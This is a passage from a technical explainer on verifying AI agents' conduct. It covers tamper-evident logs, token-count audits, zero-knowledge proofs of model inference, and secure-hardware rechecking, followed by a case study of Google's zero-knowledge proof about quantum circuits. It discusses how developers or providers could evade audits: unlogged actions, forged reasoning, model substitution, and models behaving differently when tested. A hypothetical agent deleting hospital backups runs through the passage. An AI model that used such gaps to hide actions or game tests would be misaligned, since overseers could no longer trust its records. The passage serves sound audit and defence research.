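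The developer can also prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose the log had six records when the hospital saved a copy of the root, and it now has eight. The developer sends *h*(1–4), *h*(5–6) and *h*(7–8). The auditor hashes the first two together to recover the old root. To get the new root, the auditor hashes *h*(5–6) with *h*(7–8), then hashes *h*(1–4) with the result. Because *h*(1–4) and *h*(5–6) are used in both roots, the first six records must be unchanged.

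### Why the log needs witnesses

A developer could keep two logs, one for the hospital and one for the auditor. Each would grow correctly and pass every check. The fraud can be detected only if someone compares the roots, so an outside witness has to see them. The witness checks that each new root extends the last one it saw, then signs it. If the auditor accepts only roots signed by several independent witnesses, the developer can't maintain a second log without deceiving or recruiting those witnesses.

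Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these layers on simulated logs of 10,000 agent actions. A hash chain alone caught edits at nine of ten positions, missing only the last entry. Adding Merkle trees caught all ten. Neither detected a second version of the log. When the system also published a root for each batch of 100 actions on a public blockchain, it detected a second version every time, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties can agree on one beforehand. A developer and a hospital that already have a contract could name the witnesses in it.

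Certificate Transparency does this on a large scale. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, which a certificate authority signs. In 2011 intruders at one such authority, DigiNotar, issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites. Public logs now record new certificates in Merkle trees, so website owners can look for any they did not request. Major browsers reject certificates that lack signed promises from log operators to include them. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* specifies such logs and lets anyone request a proof that a certificate is in the log together with a proof that the log has only grown.

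Logs of AI agents are less advanced. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed made changes to their records detectable. Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. To establish what the model's reasoning was on 3 March, the log would need at least a cryptographic commitment to it.

### Disclosing part of a log

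An auditor may be entitled to see only records 3 and 6 of eight. The developer can send those two in full and only the hashes of the other six. The auditor then recomputes the root to confirm that the two records are unaltered. Four hashes would be enough for this, but sending all six also lets the auditor count the withheld records directly. The same method works within a record if the developer hashes each sentence separately and builds a small tree from the hashes. The developer can then black out a patient's name and prove that the rest of the page is unchanged.

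METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's assurance that its transcripts were unredacted. If OpenAI had published the root of such a log at the time, METR could have checked this itself.

A count of withheld entries doesn't show whether any of them matter. The developer can leave some details readable, such as the session number and time, so that the auditor can choose which entries to request. It can also end each session with an entry giving the total number of records. If the total is fourteen and the auditor has thirteen, one is missing.

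Agent Flight Recorder also gives each action its own derived key, so the operator can reveal some actions without revealing the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that this protection depends on a cooperative audit, because an authority could compel the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch.

### Events that nobody logged

None of these methods can reveal an event that the developer never logged. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs them. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and does not log it. The two logs are identical, so any check that reads only the log must give the same result for both, and can never safely confirm that every email had approval. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the root don't help,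 because they are also identical in both histories.

Zhao also reports a test of logs that agent software kept about itself. The testers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Disproving a claim is easier than confirming it. If the developer says that no copy of the model recognised the backups, one genuine record of a copy that did is enough to disprove it, but harmless records cannot confirm it, however many there are, unless the auditor knows from another source how many there should be. The EU AI Act's rules on automatic logging for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, will not settle this because they do not specify which records would prove a given claim.

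Certificate Transparency largely avoids the problem of missing records because browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes a secret certificate much less useful to an attacker. No comparable check prevents a model from acting on unlogged reasoning. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a log is complete by construction only if no action can take effect before its entry exists. Telling an agent to log its own actions does not meet this standard.

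Shaw's system follows a similar rule. It saves each decision before sending it, and returns an error if the save fails. In 70 runs with deliberate crashes, network failures and full disks, Shaw compared 155,946 requests with the log and found that the log contained every decision the system had returned. It also contained decisions that arrived too late or not at all, so an entry does not prove that the agent acted. On the laptop Shaw used, one customer could get about 58 decisions a second. The runs simulated accidents, but a dishonest operator could still change the software or let an agent bypass it.

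### Records that other people keep

The hospital's storage system has its own log of what happened on 3 March. If a second copy of the model opened the folder before the deletion, that log may show two visits where the developer's records mention one. *Notarized Agents* (Juan Figuera, 2026) describes a scheme in which every service that an agent contacts signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a witnessed log. The agent's operator cannot forge these receipts. But an agent that contacts no service leaves no receipts, a service may collude with the operator, and services currently have little reason to issue them. A receipt would also show only that the second copy had opened the folder, not what it had thought.

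Sequence numbers can reveal missing records. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders for model calls, tool use, memory writes, task delegation and messages between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a log that jumps from 40 to 42 is missing one. The developer must not control the numbering, or it could drop an entry and renumber the rest. Activity through an unmonitored channel never gets a number, so it leaves no gap in the log.

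The token count on the bill may be the most practical check, because a provider that hides a record still wants to be paid for it. A two-page record is roughly 1,500 tokens. If the provider charged the hospital for 4,000 reasoning tokens in that session, about 2,500 are unaccounted for, and the auditor can ask for them. If a broker passes requests between customer and provider, the bill may count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses signed receipts from the provider to match charges to actual requests, which adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

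### Auditing hidden reasoning tokens

The bill is useful only if the token count is true, and a provider that charges by the token gains by exaggerating it. *CoIn*, the scheme that commits to fingerprints of the hidden tokens in a Merkle tree, therefore adds a check on their content. The auditor chooses an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and the provider runs its reasoning through it. Two small neural networks then test whether sampled tokens fit the passage around them and whether the passage is related to the final answer.

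An audit starts with about 30% of the passages and samples a tenth of the tokens in each. If the results look suspicious, it checks more passages until the provider passes or it has checked them all. A provider that fails may have to show the customer the original reasoning.

CoIn was tested on reasoning from the open model DeepSeek-R1, padded with random words, repeated text and reasoning from other problems. It detected up to 94.7% of the padded samples when there were three fake tokens for every real one. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, it detected 40.1%. The network that compares passages with answers classified about 88% of honest text correctly.

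These figures assume that the provider cooperates and that customers trust the auditor. CoIn looks for irrelevant padding, but someone forging the hospital's two pages would make them fit the deletion closely. CoIn was also not designed to detect missing text, such as a record the provider leaves out.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* describes PALACE, which estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer, without using commitments. In one test, its estimates were within a third of the true number about 64% of the time, too imprecise to reveal one missing record. PALACE also learns from examples that the provider supplies. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a provider can raise PALACE's estimates by tampering with those examples or rewriting the model's answers. The paper concludes that customers can verify token counts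 independently of the provider only if secure hardware ties the counts to the program that ran.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for actions missing from the record. All of an agent's commands would pass through a gateway on a secure chip, and the chip would sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it was running. An auditor could compare that program with a published version that logs every command. The auditor would no longer have to trust the operator to keep logging switched on, but would have to trust the chip and its signing key.

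## Proving what a model computed while its weights stay secret

If a developer's software replaces the model's reasoning with harmless text before committing to the record, the commitment won't reveal the swap. An auditor could detect it by running the model again, but would need the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer publish a commitment to the weights and later prove that they produce a given text from a given input, without revealing the weights, much as verifiable decryption proves that a decrypted text is correct without revealing the key.

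### The statement to prove

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. If the random picks all follow from a starting number, the seed, then the same weights, input and seed always lead to the same text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes this as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *W* stands for the weights, *x* for the input, *r* for the seed and *y* for the output. *F* is the model's architecture, meaning the sequence of operations without the weights.

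Before any dispute, the developer picks a random number *ρ* and publishes *C* = Commit(*W*, *ρ*), a commitment to its weights *W*. It later proves that it knows a *W* and a *ρ* such that *C* = Commit(*W*, *ρ*) and *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*). The auditor sees *C*, *x*, *r*, *y* and *F*, but not the weights, *ρ* or any activations. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proofs assume a public architecture, which some closed-weight developers would also prefer to keep secret.

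The parts correspond to those of a decryption proof:

| Verifiable decryption | Proof of a model's output |
|---|---|
| Public key | Commitment to the weights |
| Secret key | Weights, and the random number in the commitment |
| Ciphertext | Input and seed |
| Plaintext | Output |
| Decryption procedure | Architecture |
| One plaintext per ciphertext, for a given key | One output per input and seed, for given weights |

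The comparison with ElGamal is imperfect because an ElGamal public key has exactly one secret key, while a developer can commit to any weights, including those of a model that never served a customer. Someone still has to show that the hospital's agent ran on the committed weights in March.

The developer could easily invent an input, although it would struggle to replace a ciphertext from March. In June it could look for an input that makes the model write two innocent pages, and then give a valid proof. Asking the model for such pages might be enough. The developer could also keep the real input and try thousands of seeds until the model writes innocent pages. The auditor therefore needs an input that the hospital's own records confirm and a seed that the developer did not choose. Sable derives the seed from a number that the client supplies.

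### Turning a network into arithmetic

A model processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming activations by a large table of weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime, so the developer has to express these calculations in whole numbers.

Fixed-point arithmetic represents fractions as whole numbers. For example, software that counts in hundredths stores 0.37 as 37. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result in ten-thousandths, so the software has to round it back to hundredths, and the developer also has to prove that the software rounded correctly.

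Multiplication and addition make up most of the work. Suppose one unit in a layer has the weights 2 and 3 and receives the activations 4 and 5. Its result is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The formula *w*(*z*) = 2 + *z* gives the two weights when *z* is 0 and 1, and *a*(*z*) = 4 + *z* gives the two activations. Their product is *q*(*z*) = 8 + 6*z* + *z*². Working modulo 101, the developer can prove the 23 as follows:

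1. The developer sends the formula *q*. The auditor checks that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
2. The auditor picks a random number from 0 to 100, here 7, and computes *q*(7) = 99.
3. The developer opens its commitments at the point 7 only, which shows that *w*(7) = 9 and *a*(7) = 11. The auditor multiplies these and also gets 99.

A developer that claimed 24 would need a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24, such as 8 + 7*z* + *z*². At 7 this gives 106, or 5 modulo 101, which does not match. Two different formulas of this type agree at no more than two points, so the false claim has at most a 2 in 101 chance of passing. Real systems draw the random number from a much larger set. This method is called the sumcheck protocol. Doubling the number of products adds only one round.

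The 9 in the last step combines two secret weights, so it reveals a little about them. Sable doesn't hide these values behind random masks, as zero-knowledge systems do. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 such proofs.

The non-linear functions need a different technique. One common function replaces every negative number with zero, which no short formula of sums and products can express. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, a public table of permitted input-output pairs such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5). The developer proves that each hidden input and output form a pair in the table. *ZKTorch* (2025) presents software that automatically breaks models into provable blocks and supports 61 common types of layer.

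Working modulo a prime can also allow fraud. Modulo 101, the numbers 4 and 105 are the same, so a proof could pass with a sum of 4 when the true sum is 105. Sable uses a prime of about two billion, and a single sum in a large model can reach a quarter of that. Each step of the proof therefore needs a limit on how large its numbers can get.

The model must also have exactly one correct output for each input, which ordinary inference (running a trained model) does not guarantee. AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of addition varies with the hardware and with how many requests it is handling at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but if one changes a single token, every later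 token may change too.

Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the proof applies only to customers who use that version. In a test on Wikipedia text with Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights, the whole-number version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. In the hospital's case, the developer had to plan ahead. If the agent ran on an ordinary floating-point model on 3 March, the whole-number version may write different pages in June, and the developer will have no exact proof of how the March pages were produced.

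### What the proofs cost

To prove one run of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, the developer has to commit to about 600 billion numbers and prove about 700 billion table lookups. Until recently, this made proofs for large models impractical. Sanjaya and colleagues timed zkGPT, a system that proves runs of the small 2019 model GPT-2, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Running the model on 64 tokens took 95 milliseconds, and the proof took 148 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. They made proving up to 6.8 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that the machine can work on simultaneously. Storing the weights less precisely saves little time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights reduced the proving time for GPT-2 from 104.5 to 102.7 seconds, and that the length of the text made far more difference.

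In August 2026, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) judged in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the two fields were still at a very early stage of meaningful integration. Two much faster systems, Sable and FlashProve, followed in November. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The figures below come from Solberg and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Each system ran on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

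| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use per token | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B: about 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second (for 4,096 tokens) |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
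| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Other published systems take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), and those that report a comparison run 10 to 1,000 times slower than the model itself.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test to each. FlashProve does not check random picks, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. A Sable proof covers every token, the random picks and where the model stopped. For the two pages from the hospital, the auditor would want Sable's coverage and the developer would want FlashProve's secrecy, but neither system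 provides both yet. FlashProve's designers proved its protocol secure in the proof checker Lean, but they do not promise that the running code matches the protocol, and errors in proof software are themselves a risk.

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proving one disputed session is therefore cheap if the session is not much longer than the texts tested so far, but an agent that reads many files may well exceed 16,384 tokens. Proving every request would multiply a provider's computing bill by 40 or more. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, and that a continuous stream of requests needs a cheaper method.

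### Proving a random sample

A provider might quietly answer some requests with a cheaper model. If it does so for a fraction *f* of requests and the auditor demands proofs for *n* requests chosen at random, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 1%, 300 proofs give a 95% chance. If *f* is 0.1%, 300 proofs give only a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

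The provider must commit to all its outputs before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. Otherwise, it could cheat only on outputs it knows won't be checked. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system, IMMACULATE, in which the provider commits to all requests with a hash chain and produces full proofs for the sampled ones. Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day and proves one in a thousand. At 72 times the normal computation per proof, its total computation rises by about 7%. If it cheated on 1% of requests, it would go undetected on about one day in 23,000.

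This works against routine cheating but is unlikely to catch a lie about one session. The sample would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the hospital's session, so an auditor who cares about a particular session has to ask for it.

An auditor can also sample layers within a single run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs of randomly chosen layers for models from GPT-2 up to a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, though it reports only one run for the largest model. If the provider used a different model altogether, every layer is wrong, so checking any one reveals the substitution. But if the provider tampered with only one of 80 layers, an auditor who checks eight has just a 10% chance of detecting it.

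*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further and drops the zero-knowledge proof. The provider commits to all the activations from a run, then reveals those along a few random paths through the network. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, on a 7-billion-weight model. But the auditor needs the weights along a path to check it, so a closed-weight developer would reveal a small part of its weights in every audit.

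### Running the computation again

Someone who holds the weights can check a record by repeating the run, which takes about as much computation as the original. *TOPLOC* describes a compact way to make such checks. While the model runs, the software stores a fingerprint of its activations, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 12 kilobytes for the hospital's two pages. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint still matches despite small numerical differences, so the checker can use a different type of GPU. In the tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

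But the checker has to hold the model. If the model is closed, the checker must be either the developer, who is under suspicion, or someone the developer trusts with the weights. The remaining option is secure hardware on the developer's premises, which generally requires less computation than proofs.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, take that option in a system called AFTUNE. A large model does not fit in a secure processor's memory, so they divide it into blocks of consecutive layers. As the model runs, the provider stores the activations at the boundaries between blocks and sends their hashes to the client. Later the client picks some blocks to check. The secure processor loads the weights for one block at a time, checks the stored activations against the hashes, reruns the block, and compares the results. It tells the client only whether they match,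 so the weights never leave the provider. Because each block's output is the next block's input, checking every block verifies the whole run.

The comparison has to allow for rounding. Jin and colleagues divide the distance between the stored and recomputed activations by the length of the stored activation vector. If the stored values are (3, 4) and the recomputed values are (3, 4.01), the distance is 0.01 and the length is 5, so the error is 0.2%. The auditor has to set the error limit high enough for honest runs to pass but low enough to leave little room for tampering.

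With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the adjustments needed to change a model's answer were often about as small as ordinary rounding errors, so no error limit could separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors shrank by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and stayed far below the smallest adjustment that changed the answer. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32 bits as the minimum for checking inference. They add that a provider would have little time to calculate an adjustment while a customer waits for a reply, but they consider this a practical obstacle, not a guarantee.

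### Questions about training

AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. The client can check whether the provider started from the agreed base model, used the agreed data, and completed the agreed number of steps. If the record of a training run contains 1,000 blocks and the provider tampered with 100 of them, checking ten at random gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Small changes are harder to find. If the provider altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of the blocks gave only a 50% chance of detecting the change.

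For a model with 14 billion weights, AFTUNE made training 11% to 28% slower and needed 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block took between half a minute and two minutes. An auditor who wanted to know whether the hospital's agent had learned to treat old files as rubbish could use AFTUNE to confirm which data went into its fine-tuning, but only if the developer had recorded the fine-tuning as it happened.

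A zero-knowledge proof of training needs no secure hardware. The developer commits to its training data *D* and the weights *W*, and proves that *W* = Train(*D*). Scaramuzza and colleagues credit an early general version, ZkAudit (2024), to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. ZkAudit let a developer prove that it had trained a model on committed data and then answer further questions about the data or the model, without revealing the data or the weights. An auditor could ask whether a recommendation system suppressed certain content, whether the training data contained a copyrighted work, or how an answer would have changed with a different input. ZkAudit handled an image classifier and a recommendation model, both far smaller than today's language models.

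Nobody seems to have proved the full training of a large language model in this way. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for models with up to 13 billion weights, but these are sums of separate measurements of each type of operation on synthetic data.

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework for using such proofs in routine software audits. Before an audit, the company records the audit's purpose, the stage it covers (data preparation, training, inference or live monitoring), the item the auditor will examine, and the proof system. The framework then gathers the committed items and runs the proof. In their example, a company must show that an approved financial risk model produced a given result from approved data. They note that the proof is evidence about a computation, and that the auditor still has to decide whether it amounts to compliance with the law.

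### Statements about activations

The same method can cover the model's internal state. Suppose the developer has a classifier, a small program that takes the activations at one layer and produces a score for "the model has recognised these files as backups". The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a number of its own and adds the results:

*s* = *v* · *a* + *b*,

where *a* stands for the activations, *v* and *b* for the classifier's own numbers, and *s* for the score. With the activations 4 and 5 from the earlier example, *v* = (3, −2) and *b* = 1, the score is 12 − 10 + 1 = 3.

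The developer would prove that the committed weights turn the hospital's input into some hidden activations *a* at that layer, and that the classifier outputs 3 for *a*. The classifier adds one sum of products to a proof that already contains billions, and the developer can leave out all later layers. Existing systems already have most of what this proof needs. Sanjaya and colleagues commit to the hidden activations at each point where they split the proof, and *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for every layer, with a hash of the activations linking each proof to the next. No one appears to have demonstrated this with a classifier on a large language model yet.

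Each exact score reveals some information about the hidden activations, because it provides one equation relating them. If a layer has 5,000 activations, an auditor with scores from 5,000 suitably different classifiers could solve for every activation. The developer could limit how many scores the auditor can request, or prove only that a score is above or below an agreed threshold.

The choice of classifier matters more, because a developer could search in June for one that gives a convenient score on this input, then give a valid proof of that score. To prevent this, the developer should commit to the classifier, along with the weights, before the incident. Even then, the proof shows only that the score was computed correctly, not that a score of 3 means the model recognised the backups.

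### A certified model can still behave badly

Many audits concern a model's general behaviour, such as how often it makes mistakes. A developer can prove this too, by running the committed model on a set of test cases and proving how many answers were correct. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that someone could engineer an AI system to behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that a model can score over 99% on a certified accuracy test but below 30% on fresh data of the same kind, even though the cryptography is sound and the certificate is true of the test cases. They judged six of the nine published certification schemes they examined to be at least partly vulnerable.

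Their remedy is mainly a matter of order:

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. Only then does the auditor draw the test cases at random from the kind of data the model will meet in use.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge how the committed model performs on them.

Because the developer can't change the model after seeing the test, the test cases are independent of the model, and ordinary statistics apply. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t* and allows a margin *δ*. The model passes if its measured error on *n* cases is at most *t* + *δ*. Luck and colleagues show that a model whose true error is at most *t* has at most a 2*e*^(−2*nδ*²) chance of failing, and that a model whose true error is above *t* + 2*δ* has at most the same chance of passing.

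If *t* = 5% and *δ* = 2%, 10,000 test cases keep both chances below one in a thousand. The auditor can be confident that any model that passes has a true error of at most 9%. Halving the margin to 1% requires 40,000 cases. With only 1,000 cases and the 2% margin, the formula's limit on each chance is 90%, which is too weak to be useful.

Proving this many cases is now practical. At FlashProve's speed, 10,000 cases of 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one GPU. FlashProve proves a single token by default, which is enough for a test with one-word answers. With Sable, 10,000 cases of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $640, but a closed model's weights leak after 20,000 proofs, and this test would use half of them.

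The auditor needs new cases for each audit, because a developer that has seen the old ones can prepare for them. Public benchmarks are unsuitable for the same reason. The cases must also resemble real use, since a test on exam questions would reveal little about an agent that tidies up a hospital's storage.

Even a well-designed test can miss rare failures. If the agent deletes backups in one session out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 sessions has a 90% chance of including no deletions. The certificate would then be valid even though the agent could still delete the hospital's backups.

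### Connecting the certificate to the model in use

After the audit, the developer could serve customers a different model from the one that was certified. To prevent this, Luck and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment to the certified weights, perhaps with the auditor's signature. Customers can then demand proofs that their replies come from those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with a proof for each response, and suggests it could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Since proving every reply would be expensive, a provider would more likely prove a random sample and any replies that a customer disputes.

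Developers also update their models often. Each new version needs a new commitment, which takes FlashProve about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick. A certificate for the old weights does not cover the new ones, so the auditor has to test each new version on new cases. Otherwise, the hospital will be relying on results for a model it no longer uses.

Providers usually add their own instructions to a customer's request, and these can change a model's behaviour as much as new weights would. They are part of the input *x* in the proof, but the hospital knows only the part it sent. The developer would need to commit to its added instructions before the audit as well, and include that commitment in every proof. Otherwise it could pass the test with one set of instructions and serve the hospital with another, while still using the weights the auditor certified.

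## Google's proof about quantum circuits it did not publish

Systems that prove a model's output are still prototypes, but Google has already used a zero-knowledge proof to support a public claim about work it withheld. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the signatures that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. Most of the team worked at Google Quantum AI.

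Those signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography, which resembles the ElGamal example but with points on a curve in place of numbers. The private key is a number *k*, and the public key is a fixed point added to itself *k* times. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could work out *k* from the public key.

The size of the quantum computer needed depends on the circuit, which is the sequence of operations it carries out. Logical qubits are the computer's working memory, and each consists of many physical qubits that correct one another's errors. Toffoli gates are slow basic operations, and their number largely determines the running time. Babbush and colleagues said they had one circuit that needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another that needed at most 1,450 and 70 million. The lowest previously published gate count was about 200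 million, with more than twice as many qubits.

Researchers in this field normally publish their circuits so that others can check them. Babbush and colleagues feared that attackers would use these circuits before cryptocurrencies changed their cryptography. They also did not want to publish the figures without evidence, because an unsupported warning can itself damage confidence in a currency.

### What Google proved

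Most of the attack's computation is adding points on the curve, a step it repeats 28 times. Google's proof covers a single addition. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the statement is that Google has a circuit with a published hash, that the circuit needs at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total, and that it gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. For the other circuit, the limits are 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

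An ordinary computer cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but it can simulate these, because they use a restricted set of operations to do ordinary arithmetic. The team wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as its input and does the following:

1. It hashes the circuit and makes the hash public.
2. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes.
3. It simulates the circuit on every test input and stops if any answer is wrong.
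4. It counts the qubits and operations and checks them against the limits.

The team ran this program inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves what the output was without revealing the input. SP1 split the run, which took billions of steps, into pieces of about four million instructions, proved each piece, and combined the results into one proof. That proof was not yet zero-knowledge, so SP1 wrapped it in a Groth16 proof, which is zero-knowledge and only a few hundred bytes long.

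Google could not pick the test inputs directly, but it could have tried making harmless changes to a faulty circuit until the program generated tests that the circuit passed. The large number of tests prevents this. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 1,000 random tests about once in 23,000 attempts, and a computer could easily make that many. The same circuit passes 9,024 tests about once in 2¹³⁰ attempts.

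Anyone can calculate the cost of the whole attack from the cost of one addition. Each addition also needs three table lookups, which take 196,608 Toffoli gates, and the attack needs 16 more qubits. For the first circuit that gives

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

Toffoli gates and 1,191 qubits, both within the limits that Google announced.

Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* calls this calculation reasonable but notes that it is an inference from published methods, since Google did not prove the complete attack. Small errors could also accumulate. If each of the 28 additions were wrong on 1% of inputs, up to 28% of the final values could be wrong, though an attacker could probably compensate by rerunning the attack.

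The proof does not cover the most alarming figures. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes. They assumed that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, that each qubit connects to four neighbours, and that the control system reacts in ten microseconds. At 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes, but the attacker can do half of the work before seeing the victim's public key, leaving about nine minutes. No such machine exists. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits.

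Groth16 itself relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge the proof, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledge. The proof will stop being good evidence once someone builds such a computer.

### A false proof that passed

In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of the false claim that it had an even better circuit, with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the proof. The circuit contained about six million Toffoli gates and performed steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that Google's program did not check its input strictly enough, so a specially prepared circuit could keep its Toffoli gates from being counted and include impossible steps.

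SP1's cryptography correctly proved that Google's program had run on a hidden input and accepted it, but the program accepted circuits it should have rejected. The Swiss voting system had a similar weakness, because its proof was sound on paper but its software was faulty.

While the faulty program was in use, outsiders could not rule out that Google's own circuits had passed in the same way, because the proof hid the circuits. Google corrected the program and issued new proofs with the same limits. According to the publication record for Babbush and colleagues, the second version fixes a bug affecting the proof's soundness. Trail of Bits agreed that Google's scientific claims still stood.

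The corrected program has a new verification key, the short value that ties a proof to one particular compiled program. An auditor who kept using the old key would still accept forgeries. The published circuit hashes also changed, because the team had begun to hash the circuit files directly instead of the program's stored form of them. Google says the circuits are the same, but nobody can confirm this by comparing the old and new hashes. A developer that commits to its logs or weights should therefore settle the exact file format at the start. Otherwise, if the hashes changed, an auditor could not tell a routine software change from a substitution of the logs or weights.

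An auditor has to examine the program as carefully as the proof. Suppose the developer in the hospital case keeps its log secret but proves that a program searched the log and found no other record from 3 March that mentions backups. If the program skips records in an unusual format, a relevant record in that format stays hidden even though the proof is valid. The auditor needs the program's source code and should compile it independently to confirm that it produces the verification key used for the proof.

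Trail of Bits could find the errors only because Google had published its simulator and detailed instructions for producing the proof. If Google had kept the program secret, outsiders could have verified the proof without knowing what it established. In Trail of Bits' view, zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and proof systems instead of scientific experts.

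### Two months of secrecy

About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of nearly the same size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and somewhat fewer Toffoli gates, roughly 2.4 million in the version with fewer qubits and 1.9 million in the other. Schrottenloher also released the code, so anyone can now study and test a circuit of this kind.

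Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google a year earlier, responded the same day in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), writing that the team had not expected the secret to last the year. The most resource-intensive part of adding two points is a multiplication, and the team had already published a better way to multiply in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher had read the earlier papers and worked out the rest.

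Gidney expects similar secrets to leak even when no earlier paper reveals them. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Criminals and hostile governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Gidney had enjoyed the experiment but concluded, "We should just publish openly."

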